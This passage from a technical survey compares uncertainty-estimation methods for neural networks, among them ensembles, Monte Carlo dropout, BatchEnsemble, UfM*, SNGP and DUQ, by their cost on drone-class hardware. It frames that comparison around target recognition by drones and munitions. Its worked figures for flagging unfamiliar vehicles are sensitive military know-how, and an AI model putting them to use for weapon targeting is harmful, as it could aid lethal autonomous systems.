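The ensemble has a clear advantage on likelihood and the first calibration error, but not on the second. Sudhakar and colleagues warn that the second measure can hide errors because overconfidence in one range can cancel underconfidence in another, so I would give it less weight. The four methods predicted depth about equally well, getting 67% to 70% of pixels within 25% of the true depth, so the differences in likelihood mostly reflect the uncertainty estimates.

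The energy figure for dropout probably overstates what the method needs. Sudhakar and colleagues applied dropout only in the decoder, the later half of the network, which turns features into a depth map. The encoder before it gives the same output on every pass, so it needed to run only once. They do not state how many times it ran, but dropout used 1,854 mJ and ten complete networks used 1,857 mJ, so the encoder almost certainly ran ten times. If the decoder used, say, half the energy of each pass, running the encoder once would have halved the energy added by the extra passes. The outputs, and therefore the poor scores, would have been the same.

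Even the ensemble gave no adequate warning when the scenes were very different, despite using ten times the energy. Sudhakar and colleagues ran the indoor networks on outdoor scenes of forests, streets and cities, where their accuracy was close to zero but the ensemble's uncertainty stayed comparatively low. Disagreement between members cannot exceed the range of depths they predict, so if networks trained on rooms all predict distances of a few metres, they will roughly agree about a building 80 metres away.

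The computing demands measured for depth estimation should carry over to target recognition, since they depend on the size of the network and the number of passes, but the ranking of methods may not. A depth network outputs a distance for each pixel, while a recognition network chooses from a list of types, and new rooms are unfamiliar in a different way from a new vehicle. Sudhakar and colleagues measured these baselines to test their own method, which needs less computation and compares successive views of the same scene.

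### Object detectors

Timings of repeated passes in object detectors mostly show the same pattern, though some come from much larger computers than a drone could carry. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) used an RTX A5000, a graphics card for desktop workstations. The plain detector took 35 ms per image, and Monte Carlo dropout took 190 ms, or about five images a second. Adding an output for aleatoric uncertainty did not measurably slow the detector, which then took 32 ms. Dropout lowered performance on one set of driving images but gave the best results on two others, which included more varied weather and times of day.

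*GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports timings for both methods on detectors of the DETR type, which use a transformer to find objects. One pass took 10.7 ms and a deep ensemble took 53.4 ms, five times as long. The dropout variant took 18.4 ms, only 1.7 times as long as one pass, so it must have repeated or batched just part of the work. The ensemble had only about twice as many weights as one network, so its members presumably shared some of them.

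Dropout improved results much more relative to its running time here than in the depth study. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a combined score for detection and uncertainty rose from 9.4 with one pass to 18.9 with dropout and 19.3 with the ensemble. The ensemble was also better calibrated, with an error of 9.8 against 10.9 for dropout. Partial dropout came close to a full ensemble in about a third of the running time, although neither score measures whether the detector flags unfamiliar types of object.

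The public evidence for small boards is older. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) compared Monte Carlo dropout with a single-pass method on two Jetsons, the Nano and the TX2 (the module found in the Russian Klin drone). The single-pass method took 9 to 19 ms per input, at most 20% longer than a plain network. Dropout was 20 to 28 times slower, taking at least 180 ms per input, and energy use followed a similar pattern. The networks tested were not object detectors, and the gap depends on how many passes the comparison used.

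Rey and colleagues ran the small YOLOv8, a modern detector, in a full video system on an Orin NX. For this detector, the scaling rule gives roughly 107 ms per image for an ensemble of five networks and 197 ms for ten dropout passes. At 20 m/s, a drone would travel about 2 m per uncertainty estimate with the ensemble and 4 m with dropout. These times are calculated, not measured, and dropout limited to the head would be faster.

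### Microcontrollers

On the smallest computers, memory is a tighter limit than processing time. A microcontroller is a single chip with its own processor and memory that can run on milliwatts, far less power than a Jetson uses. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty methods on two microcontrollers. The smaller has at most 256 KB of permanent storage and 64 KB of working memory.

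Lamaakal and colleagues used a compact network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and a smaller one that recognises spoken commands. On the smaller chip, a deep ensemble of the photograph network did not fit in memory, but an ensemble of the speech network did. An early-exit ensemble adds outputs partway through a single network and averages them. This avoids storing several networks, but it keeps large intermediate results in working memory, and the photograph version did not fit either. They left Monte Carlo dropout out of the chip tests because it needs a dropout module, which they considered impractical on a microcontroller.

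Their own method, TCUQ, uses one forward pass per input and compares the result with recent ones. The chip stores outputs from the last 16 images, or the last 20 audio inputs, and computes four signals:

1. How far the class probabilities have moved from those one, two and four steps earlier.
2. How much the network's internal features have changed over the same steps.
3. How often the predicted label has changed.
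4. How unsure the current prediction is, judged by its highest probability and its lead over the runner-up.

A weighted sum combines these into a single score. The weights come from labelled examples that include distorted and unfamiliar inputs, so the designers need some idea in advance of what unfamiliar inputs look like. The chip adjusts its threshold as data arrive and gives no answer when the score exceeds it, within a set limit on how often this may happen.

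On the photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, TCUQ reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the deep ensemble, 0.89 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.88 for the plain network's own confidence. On speech, all four scored between 0.89 and 0.91. The ensemble's extra storage therefore improved AUROC by at most 0.04 over a plain network.

The speed comparisons are less reliable. For the speech task on the smaller chip, Lamaakal and colleagues report in one place that TCUQ was 43% faster than the deep ensemble and took 43% less storage. Elsewhere they report that it was 24% to 31% faster than the two kinds of ensemble and took 15% to 22% less storage. Both speed figures are lower than the scaling rule predicts. Their default ensemble has five networks, which should take about five times as long as one, so a single-pass method should be about 80% faster. The ensembles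 on the chips may have had fewer or smaller networks. If so, the result that matters most for a buyer is stronger, because even a reduced ensemble did not fit.

TCUQ has a weakness in target recognition that these tests would not expose. Three of its four signals measure change from one moment to the next. If a network consistently mistakes an unfamiliar vehicle for a tank as the drone approaches, its outputs hardly change, and only the fourth signal, the network's own confidence, can flag the error.

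## Can sampling and ensembles be made cheap enough to keep?

A full ensemble needs a lot of computation because every member runs every layer on every image. It needs less if the members share most of their layers, if one pass produces several predictions, or if the members take turns on successive video frames. A drone can also run the ensemble only on the few objects whose identification is in doubt. All of these methods risk making the predictions too similar, which would weaken the disagreement that flags an unfamiliar target.

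### Repeating only the last layers

Running the backbone once and repeating only the head on its stored output saves the most time when the head is a small share of the total. Last-layer dropout repeats a single head, switching off different units each time. A sub-ensemble instead runs several heads on one shared backbone, each trained from different random starting weights.

Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, timed last-layer dropout on the CPU, not the GPU, of a Jetson Nano. Their network marked the pixels of a photograph that show a person. One pass took 0.9 seconds, and three full dropout passes took 2.8 seconds. Running the backbone once and the later layers three times took 1.4 seconds, which implies that those layers account for about 28% of a pass. Running the backbone once and the later layers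 ten times would then take about 3.5 times as long as one pass.

Storing the backbone's output reduced computation without changing the predictions. A true ensemble of three networks still outperformed dropout, but took 2.7 seconds. The ensemble's overlap with the correct outline was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, against 0.86 for dropout and 0.79 for one plain network. Its calibration error was 0.007, against 0.013 for dropout and 0.035 for the plain network.

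Rock and colleagues also changed dropout to switch off whole feature maps (the grids of values that a layer computes across the image) instead of single values, which made the passes differ more. Software can then skip the dropped maps, and in preliminary tests a 75% dropout rate sped up computation by up to 3.8 times. They also used a higher dropout rate in operation than in training, typically 30% after training at 10%. On small photographs with heavy artificial corruption, this matched or beat a three-network ensemble. However, the dropout network was three times as wide as each ensemble member and had roughly three times as many weights as the whole ensemble, so the test does not show that dropout is better at equal size.

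Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026), in *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models*, tested sub-ensembles on Depth Anything V2, a depth network pretrained on a very large collection of images. They left out full deep ensembles because each member must start from random weights, which would erase the pretraining. The same problem arises for any target recogniser built on a pretrained network. A sub-ensemble avoids it by keeping the pretrained encoder and starting only the heads at random. Each training batch updated one randomly chosen head, so training took only 5% to 10% longer.

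| Network size | One pass | Ten heads on one encoder | Ten dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.9 ms | 36.5 ms | 128.4 ms |
| Base | 24.9 ms | 61.9 ms | 248.4 ms |
| Large | 57.1 ms | 131.6 ms | 569.8 ms |

Ten heads took 2.8 times as long as one pass in the small network and 2.3 times as long in the large one, where the head accounts for a smaller share of the computation. They also nearly doubled the number of weights in the small network, from 24.8 to 49.3 million. Landgraf and colleagues used A100 data-centre chips, so a Jetson would be much slower, although the ratios might be similar.

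The extra heads often gave little benefit. A single network with an added output for the noise in its answer took 12.9 ms, the same as the plain network. Its uncertainty ranked the errors better than the sub-ensemble's at all three sizes on indoor scenes and household objects, but the sub-ensemble did slightly better on street scenes at the two larger sizes.

The worst result for a drone designer came from the aerial photographs, where the correlation between uncertainty and actual error was between −0.04 and 0.13 for all five methods that Landgraf and colleagues tested, at every network size. The plain networks were within 25% of the true distance on 97% to 98% of the pixels, so there were few large errors to find, but the uncertainty scores hardly helped to find them.

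### Several networks inside one

BatchEnsemble gives all members one shared set of weights and a few private numbers each. If W[a, b] is the shared weight that connects input a to output b, member i uses

Wᵢ[a, b] = W[a, b] × rᵢ[a] × sᵢ[b]

where rᵢ and sᵢ are short lists that belong to that member. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Ten members therefore add about 4% to the storage for that layer, while ten separate networks would add 900%.

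Sudhakar and colleagues measured a ten-member BatchEnsemble on the Jetson AGX Orin, using the Monodepth2 depth network. It added 2 MB of memory, less than 0.2% of what the full ensemble added. It also added 1,580 mJ of energy per image, 85% of what the full ensemble added, because every member runs a complete pass. Its negative log-likelihood was 2.15, worse than the full ensemble's but better than Monte Carlo dropout's. Members that share nearly all their weights presumably cannot learn solutions as distinct as those of separate networks.

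On a Jetson, inference time is a much tighter limit than memory, so BatchEnsemble's memory savings matter less. The method may suit a microcontroller better, where a full ensemble may not fit in memory, if the application can wait for several passes.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) needs only one pass. The first layer accepts M images stacked together, and the last layer gives M predictions. In training, the M images are different and each prediction has to match its own image, so the network learns M nearly independent sub-networks within one set of weights. In use, the software feeds in M copies of one image and compares the M predictions. The sub-networks have to fit within the capacity of a single network. A large network usually has room for them, but a compact detector chosen for a drone may not.

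Packed-Ensembles make the division explicit. They split each layer's channels into M groups with no connections between them, so that M narrow networks run side by side in one pass. The number of multiplications in a layer grows with the square of its width. If the designer first widens the network by a factor α and then splits it, the cost relative to the original is

α² / M

With α = 2 and M = 4, the packed network contains four members, each half as wide as the original network, and needs the same number of multiplications as the original. Graphics chips often run divided layers less efficiently than the multiplication count suggests, so only timing the network on the actual board would show how fast it runs. Sudhakar and colleagues tested neither MIMO nor Packed-Ensembles, and their BatchEnsemble figures do not apply to either, because the three methods differ in what their members share.

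### Two detector methods from 2026

*GroupEnsemble* applies to DETR-type detectors, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder uses a set of object queries, learned vectors that each search the features for one object. A common technique speeds up training by using five separate groups of queries, then discards four of them after training. GroupEnsemble keeps all five. A mask stops queries in different groups from exchanging information, so one decoder pass yields five complete lists of detections.

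The software then merges boxes that have the same label and overlap closely. The spread of the merged boxes measures uncertainty about position. The final confidence is the highest confidence in the cluster multiplied by the share of groups that contributed a box to it. Suppose three of five groups label a vehicle a tank, with a top confidence of 0.9, and the other two label it a truck, with a top confidence of 0.8. Because boxes with different labels do not merge, the detector reports a tank at 0.54 and a truck at 0.32 in the same place. Disagreement about type appears as two weak detections, and a system has to compare overlapping boxes to detect it.

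On street scenes, the method scored 18.8 on the combined measure of detection and uncertainty, about the same as dropout and the ensemble. Using five query groups with dropout switched on raised the score to 21.4. Much of the improvement over the plain detector comes from estimating position uncertainty at all, which the plain detector does not do.

The ensemble's advantage was in calibration, and it grew in fog. On clear streets, the ensemble's calibration error was 9.8 and GroupEnsemble's was 10.4. In simulated fog with 150 metres of visibility, the error was 12.1 for the ensemble, 14.4 for GroupEnsemble and 17.1 for the plain detector. The fog also cut the plain detector's average precision from 37.8 to 26.1.

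GroupEnsemble took 18.4 ms, the same as dropout, but all the published times cover only the decoder, running on an A6000 workstation card. All the methods used one frozen encoder, so the "deep ensemble" was a sub-ensemble, and five fully separate networks might have scored higher. Each extra query group added only about 2 ms, probably because a large card has idle capacity. A Jetson has less, so five groups there could take closer to the time of five decoder runs.

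Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested a variant of dropout that removes whole blocks of layers. Most modern image networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction F(x) to its input x. In each pass, stochastic depth replaces the block's output with

x + (b / p) × F(x)

where b is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. When b is 0 the input goes through unchanged, as if the block were missing. Dividing by p keeps the average output the same.

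Müller and colleagues compared this with ordinary dropout on three detectors trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. One of their measures, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, tracks how accuracy improves as the system discards its most uncertain detections. Higher values are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Detector | Method | Average precision | Calibration error | Accuracy-rejection area |
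|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (largest version) | Dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8 (largest version) | Stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETR (extra-large) | Dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETR (extra-large) | Stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |

Each row shows the best of many settings for that method. The setting that mattered most was the confidence threshold below which the detector discards a box. For YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, this threshold differed between the methods, so part of the advantage may come from it.

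Müller and colleagues describe the method as computationally efficient, but it needs T full passes, and every row in the table used T = 20. They ran it on an RTX 3090 desktop card and reported no running times. Their procedure computes each block's correction before deciding whether to discard it, so dropping a block saves no computation. On an Orin NX, 20 passes of even the small YOLOv8 would take about 0.38 seconds by the scaling rule.

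A designer could avoid some of this computation. The best YOLOv8 setting gave each of the first 15 layers a 5% chance of dropping out. If each layer counts as one block, about 46% of passes drop nothing and give identical answers, so the software could compute that answer once and reuse it.

Putting the randomness late in the network would also let the software store the earlier layers' output and reuse it for each sample. In RT-DETR, randomizing only the last of the modified layers gave a better accuracy-rejection area than randomizing only the first (0.908 against 0.874) and a lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.063). In YOLOv8, randomizing the last layer also gave the better area, but randomizing the first gave better calibration. On these two detectors, the option that needs less computation therefore did not worsen ranking.

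Neither 2026 method was tested on object types missing from the training data. The closest evidence comes from images that show the familiar COCO classes as sketches, cartoons and tattoos. The supplement to *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* reports that on tattoos the average precision of YOLOv8 with stochastic depth fell from 0.491 to 0.148, while its average entropy rose by only 21%. In Faster R-CNN the entropy more than doubled. The two detectors calculate entropy differently, so the raw values are not comparable, but a 21% rise makes it hard to set a threshold that separates sound detections from failing ones.

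### One member per video frame

A camera on a moving platform sees the same scene many times. An ensemble of ten can therefore run its first member on the first frame, its second on the next, and so on, at a cost of one pass per frame. The software then has to compare answers about the same part of the scene from different viewpoints. UfM\*, the method that Sudhakar and colleagues built for depth estimation, does this in five steps:

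1. Run one network on the new frame to get a depth for every pixel.
2. Group neighbouring pixels into a small number of blobs in three-dimensional space. Each blob is a Gaussian, described by its centre, its shape and a weight for the number of pixels behind it.
3. Use the camera's movement to work out where the blobs from previous frames should appear in the new image, and match each new blob with the old ones it overlaps there. Matching in the image and not in space means that two blobs can correspond even when their depths disagree.
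4. Measure how far apart the matched blobs are in space, add this to a running average, and merge the blobs. The map that builds up over a whole room holds only a few hundred.
5. Give each pixel a disagreement value from the blobs near it, and add this to the network's own noise estimate, if it has one.

The distance in step 4 is the squared Wasserstein distance, which adds the squared gap between the two distributions' centres to a term for their difference in shape. If one frame puts the back of a chair 2.0 metres away, the next puts it at 2.4 metres, and the two distributions have the same shape, the squared distance is 0.16 m². With equal weights and no earlier disagreement, the running average becomes 0.08 m². If the network's own variance was 0.01 m², the total variance is now 0.09 m², so the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.3 metres. For a prediction that is wrong by 0.5 metres,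 the negative log-likelihood drops from 11.1 to 1.1.

UfM\* works with any depth network and needs no retraining. Sudhakar and colleagues combined it with each method they had measured on the Orin and tested the combinations on 100 indoor sequences unlike the training scenes. The energy figures show how much estimating uncertainty adds to one pass.

| Method | Likelihood score alone | Likelihood score with UfM\* | Energy alone | Energy with UfM\* | Memory with UfM\* |
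|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 1.33 | 0.96 | 1,857 mJ | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 2.15 | 1.01 | 1,580 mJ | 123 mJ | 2 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.87 | 1.12 | 1,854 mJ | 61 mJ | 0.03 MB |
| Evidential network | 3.51 | 1.12 | 30 mJ | 74 mJ | 0.05 MB |
| Noise output only | 4.10 | 1.11 | 10 mJ | 61 mJ | 0.04 MB |

Lower scores are better on this measure, and all five methods with UfM\* scored lower than the ordinary ensemble. The 95% intervals on the UfM\* scores are about ±0.15 to ±0.19, so the differences between them are within the margin of error. A single network with a noise output did almost as well as ten alternating networks, which suggests that most of the benefit came from comparing views and little from changing networks. That single-network version had calibration errors 24% to 28% lower than the ensemble's and used 3% of the energy.

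Alternating networks loses the accuracy gained by averaging them. The ensemble estimated depth to within 25% of the true value for 70% of pixels, compared with 68% for the alternating version. Running all ten networks on every frame and also comparing views gave the best likelihood score, 0.72, but used 1,810 mJ.

The matching and merging took 24 ms per frame on two of the Orin's CPU cores, which left the GPU free. Step 5 took most of that time because it works pixel by pixel, and an application that needs only one score per image could sample fewer pixels. Sudhakar and colleagues also ran the method on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5 and a small camera accelerator, using a compact, low-precision depth network. The system kept up with 30 frames a second, and the uncertainty estimate used 63 mJ per image.

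These savings depend on conditions that a weapon or drone may not meet. UfM\* assumes that the camera's position and direction are known at every frame. The tests took these from software that tracks the camera through the scene, and the energy figures leave out the energy used for tracking. Modest position errors did little harm, but larger ones did more. A drone that already navigates by camera would have an estimate of its position and direction, but any drone that lost its position would also lose the uncertainty estimate.

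The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A vehicle driving across the view would appear at a different place in each frame and count as disagreement even if every depth were right. The frames must overlap as well. The benefit shrank towards zero as the gaps between frames grew, because a region seen in only one frame has no second depth estimate for comparison.

UfM\* shares the ensemble's worst failure. When the indoor networks were run on forest and street scenes, their uncertainty stayed low with UfM\* too, because they placed everything within a few metres, whatever the viewpoint.

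Target recognition needs a class for each object rather than a depth for each pixel, so a designer could replace the three-dimensional map with an ordinary tracker. Sudhakar and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who used a network that labels each pixel by class and spread its dropout passes over a video by following pixels from frame to frame. A target recogniser could similarly follow a vehicle's box, run a different ensemble member on each frame, and compute the mutual information from the last ten outputs.

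Running a different ensemble member on each frame would tolerate a moving vehicle as long as the tracker held it. It would also improve on comparing one network's successive outputs, because a mistake specific to one network would conflict with the next network's answer. However, the answers could also differ because a familiar vehicle turned, and the designer would have to separate that effect from disagreement between members. The first full score would take ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames a second, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s would cover 10 metres.

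### Running the ensemble only on doubtful objects

A quadcopter watching a road sees mostly familiar vehicles, and running an ensemble on each of them wastes energy. Selective use puts a cheap check, such as the highest softmax value or a noise output, on every object and sends only the doubtful ones to the ensemble. The average cost per object is

C = c + f × e

where c is the cost of one pass with the check, e is the extra cost of the ensemble, and f is the share of objects that the check finds doubtful. That share has two parts. If u is the share of objects that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that the check catches, and a the share of familiar objects that it flags by mistake, then

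f = u × d + (1 − u) × a

The Orin measurements for Monodepth2 can stand in for those of a recognition network of similar size that examines one object at a time. One pass with a noise output takes 29 ms and about 0.22 J, and the rest of the ensemble adds 252 ms and 1.86 J. Suppose one object in twenty is unfamiliar, and the check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. Then f, the fraction of objects that go to the full ensemble, is 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135. The average is 63 ms and 0.47 J per object, both under a quarter of what the ensemble would use on every object. Most of the ensemble runs are on familiar objects, because those are far more common.

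Some frames take much longer than the average. Each doubtful object still takes about 280 ms, so three in one frame would take more than 0.8 seconds. Doubtful objects also tend to appear together, when the drone reaches an area with new equipment or the weather changes. Spreading the ensemble members over several frames helps here too, because the drone can track a doubtful vehicle and run one extra member on it per frame, leaving the rest of each frame's compute time for everything else.

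The scheme fails when the lightweight check is confidently wrong, because the object never reaches the ensemble. In the example, the check passes a fifth of the unfamiliar targets as familiar. If the ensemble then flags 90% of the rest as unfamiliar, the two stages together catch 72% of the unfamiliar targets, fewer than either would catch alone.

The second stage reduces false alarms. On its own, the check raises 9.5 false flags for every 4 true ones. If the ensemble clears 80% of the familiar objects sent to it, the pair raises 1.9 false flags for every 3.6 true ones. That is a large gain for an operator watching many feeds, but the pair still misses 28% of unknown objects, which is too many for a munition that must avoid firing at an unknown vehicle.

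Loosening the check recovers some of the misses but raises the average time, to 155 ms if half of all objects go to the ensemble. Even a loose threshold cannot catch a near unfamiliar target that the network labels with more confidence than most familiar ones. In Lee and Kim's radar test, the highest softmax value worked for one choice of training types but not for another, which shows how this can happen.

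The check should therefore fail on different objects than the network's own confidence does, which is one attraction of distance-aware networks. A designer can also send a random 2% of the accepted objects to the ensemble anyway. This adds about 4 ms to the average processing time and will catch very few misses in flight, but the recordings will later show roughly how often the ensemble flags objects that the check accepted.

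### Calculating the spread, and chips built for sampling

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a spread by trial, but for a simple layer the spread follows from a formula. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ, and dropout keeps each input with probability q. Over all possible draws, the sum has

mean = q × Σ wᵢxᵢ

variance = q(1 − q) × Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and q = 0.5, the four equally likely sums are 0, 2, −1 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 1.25, matching the formulas. An analytic approximation carries a mean and a variance, instead of a single value, through every layer in one pass. The result is approximate because the outputs of later layers depend on one another and the functions between layers are nonlinear.

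*The Benefit of the Doubt* extends this calculation to the convolutional layers that image networks use, and works on networks already trained with dropout. This is the single-pass method that took at most 20% longer than a plain network on two Jetsons, and it used up to 28 times less energy than repeated passes. Those tests involved classification, so they are closer to target recognition than the depth studies are. Because the method approximates the result of many dropout passes, it should also tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, as dropout does.

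Special hardware can reduce the time or energy each sample takes. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Designers can build in a generator of random dropout masks and several copies of the network's last layers that run in parallel. Compute-in-memory chips multiply inside the memory cells that hold the weights, which avoids moving the weights for every pass. Electrical noise in those cells can supply some of the randomness.

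The measurements supporting the less demanding methods were made on Jetsons, a Raspberry Pi and workstation or data-centre cards, so they can't be used to estimate what either kind of chip would save. Using either chip would also mean replacing the commercial modules that small drones now carry and the software written for them. A vendor offering either chip should supply its energy per image, measured on the whole board, and the same figure for a Jetson that runs the same network and repeats only its last layers.

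## How can a network recognise unfamiliar input in a single pass?

A network can flag an unfamiliar target in one forward pass if it can measure how far the target is from the training data. Researchers call such methods distance-aware because their uncertainty rises with that distance. An ordinary classifier measures how far an image is from the boundaries between known classes, so it can assign an unfamiliar vehicle to one of those classes with high confidence.

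Distance-aware methods compare inputs by their features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that a network computes just before its output layer. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because moving the same tank a metre to the left changes thousands of them.

### Feature collapse

Comparing an input's features with those of known classes fails if the network gives an unfamiliar vehicle the same features as a known one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. A network trained only to separate known classes can discard any information it doesn't need for that task. For example, a network that has to tell tanks from trucks might rely on the tracks alone. A bulldozer also has tracks, so its features could resemble those of a tank. The later layers receive only the features, so they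 could not tell the two apart.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with two measurements, both usually between −3 and 3, and a label that depends only on whether the first is positive. The best possible classifier ignores the second measurement, so it treats an input of (1, 1000) as ordinary, although nothing like it appeared in training.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found the same effect in image networks in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They trained three networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The features of clothing overlapped with those of digits in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but separated from them in a ResNet-18 with a constraint on its layers. A better output layer does not fix such overlap. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021),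 a plain network with a distance-based output layer remained certain about two-dimensional points far from its training data.

### Keeping different inputs apart

The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. If x and x′ are two inputs, d is the distance between them and h(x) stands for the features of x, the two-sided or bi-Lipschitz bound is

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

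where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, because inputs that differ must have features that differ. The upper limit keeps small disturbances, such as sensor noise, from moving the features a long way. An upper limit alone is not enough, since a network that gives every image identical features satisfies it.

Residual networks make the bound easier to enforce, because each block only adds a correction to its input. Suppose the correction can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most α, with α below 1. Two inputs that start one unit apart then leave the block between 1 − α and 1 + α units apart. After n blocks the limits are

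L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, the final distance lies between 0.28 and 3.1. With α = 0.5 it lies between 0.0002 and 130, which guarantees very little.

Spectral normalisation is the most common way to control α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. After each training step, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies all the weights by c divided by the norm. For example, a layer that stretches inputs threefold in one direction and halves them in another has a norm of 3. With c = 0.95, the software scales these factors down to 0.95 and about 0.16.

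Practical networks do not meet the conditions of the proof. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) had to set c = 6 for an image network, because tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. With a limit this loose, the proof guarantees no minimum distance. The researchers suggest that the software may estimate the norm of these layers imprecisely, or that some other mechanism explains the good results. Image networks also compress an image into far fewer numbers than it has pixels, which must lose some information.

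Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that preserving distance may also make classification less accurate, because it forces the network to respond to every change in the input, and many changes are irrelevant. In Shaya's radar tests, the ground around a vehicle was enough to identify its type in most cases. A distance-aware network could therefore flag a familiar tank as unfamiliar because it stands on new terrain.

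### SNGP

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer. They began by asking what a network should report when it may be looking at something outside its training data. If the worst case matters most, the best answer mixes the network's own probabilities with an even split over the K known classes:

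p(class) = P(familiar) × p_network(class) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

Suppose a network with ten classes gives "tank" 90%, but there is only a 30% chance that the object is of a familiar type. If an unfamiliar object is given equal probability across the ten classes, the combined probability of "tank" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. A network can come close to this only if it can judge how familiar an input is, which is why "Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness" treats distance-awareness as a requirement.

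The worst-case assumption is cautious. In a follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note that unequal class probabilities still make sense when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. For a new variant of a known tank, an operator might well prefer "probably a tank" to equal probabilities for ten vehicle types.

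The output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a variance for each input. Its variance is low near the training data and rises to a maximum far away. The model compares two images through a similarity that depends on the distance r between their features:

k = exp(−r² / 2)

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.0003 at 4. An exact Gaussian process would compare each new object with every training image, and its training time would grow with the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids both problems in four steps.

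**Random Fourier features.** The layer multiplies the features h by a matrix W of random numbers, adds random offsets b, and takes cosines:

Φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b)

The software draws W and b once and then keeps them fixed. Φ is a list of D numbers, where D is 1,024 in the image experiments. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately the similarity k. The score for each class is a weighted sum, Φᵀβ, and training adjusts only the weights β and the layers below.

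**Laplace covariance.** During the last pass through the training data, the software adds up how well the training images cover each direction among the D numbers. For one class,

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over training images, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the class for image i. Inverting the total gives the covariance matrix Σ, which says how uncertain the weights β remain. The inversion happens once, before deployment.

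For a new object, the variance is Φᵀ Σ Φ. Suppose 100 training images each have the value 1 in one direction, and the network gives each of them a probability of 90%. Each image contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which adds 9 to a starting value of 1. The variance is the reciprocal of that total, 0.1, compared with 1 in a direction with no training images. If the network instead gives every image 99.9%, the total is only 1.1 and the variance is 0.91, almost as high as in a direction with no training images. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues used a starting value of 0.001 instead of 1. The variances then become about 10 in the direction with training images and 1,000 in the one without, which are easy to tell apart.

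**Mean-field softmax.** The last step divides the class scores by a number that grows with the variance, and then applies the softmax:

p = softmax( scores / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) )

An ordinary softmax turns a gap of 5 between two class scores into 99.3% confidence. Accounting for a variance of 10 lowers that to 90%, and a variance of 1,000 lowers it to 56%. Far from the training data, the scores also shrink towards zero, which pushes the result closer to an even split. The designer can scale the variance using a small set of familiar images so that confidence matches accuracy.

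The 2020 version instead drew ten random sets of scores and averaged their softmax outputs, which repeats only the last calculation. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the formula performed similarly. They recommend the formula for small devices, where random sampling may be awkward.

Softmax probabilities discard part of the signal, because they depend only on the gaps between scores and not on their size. For K classes with scores s, Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper therefore flags objects with the Dempster-Shafer score:

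u = K / (K + Σ exp(s))

If all ten scores are zero, u is 0.5, and if one rises to 10, u drops to 0.0005. In the 2022 tests, for a network trained on small photographs, using u raised the AUROC for recognising house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.960 to 0.984.

### DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with one reference point, or centroid, per class. A weight matrix W_c for class c turns the features into a list of n numbers, and the class score depends on how close that list lies to the centroid e_c:

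K_c = exp( −(1/n) ‖W_c h − e_c‖² / 2σ² )

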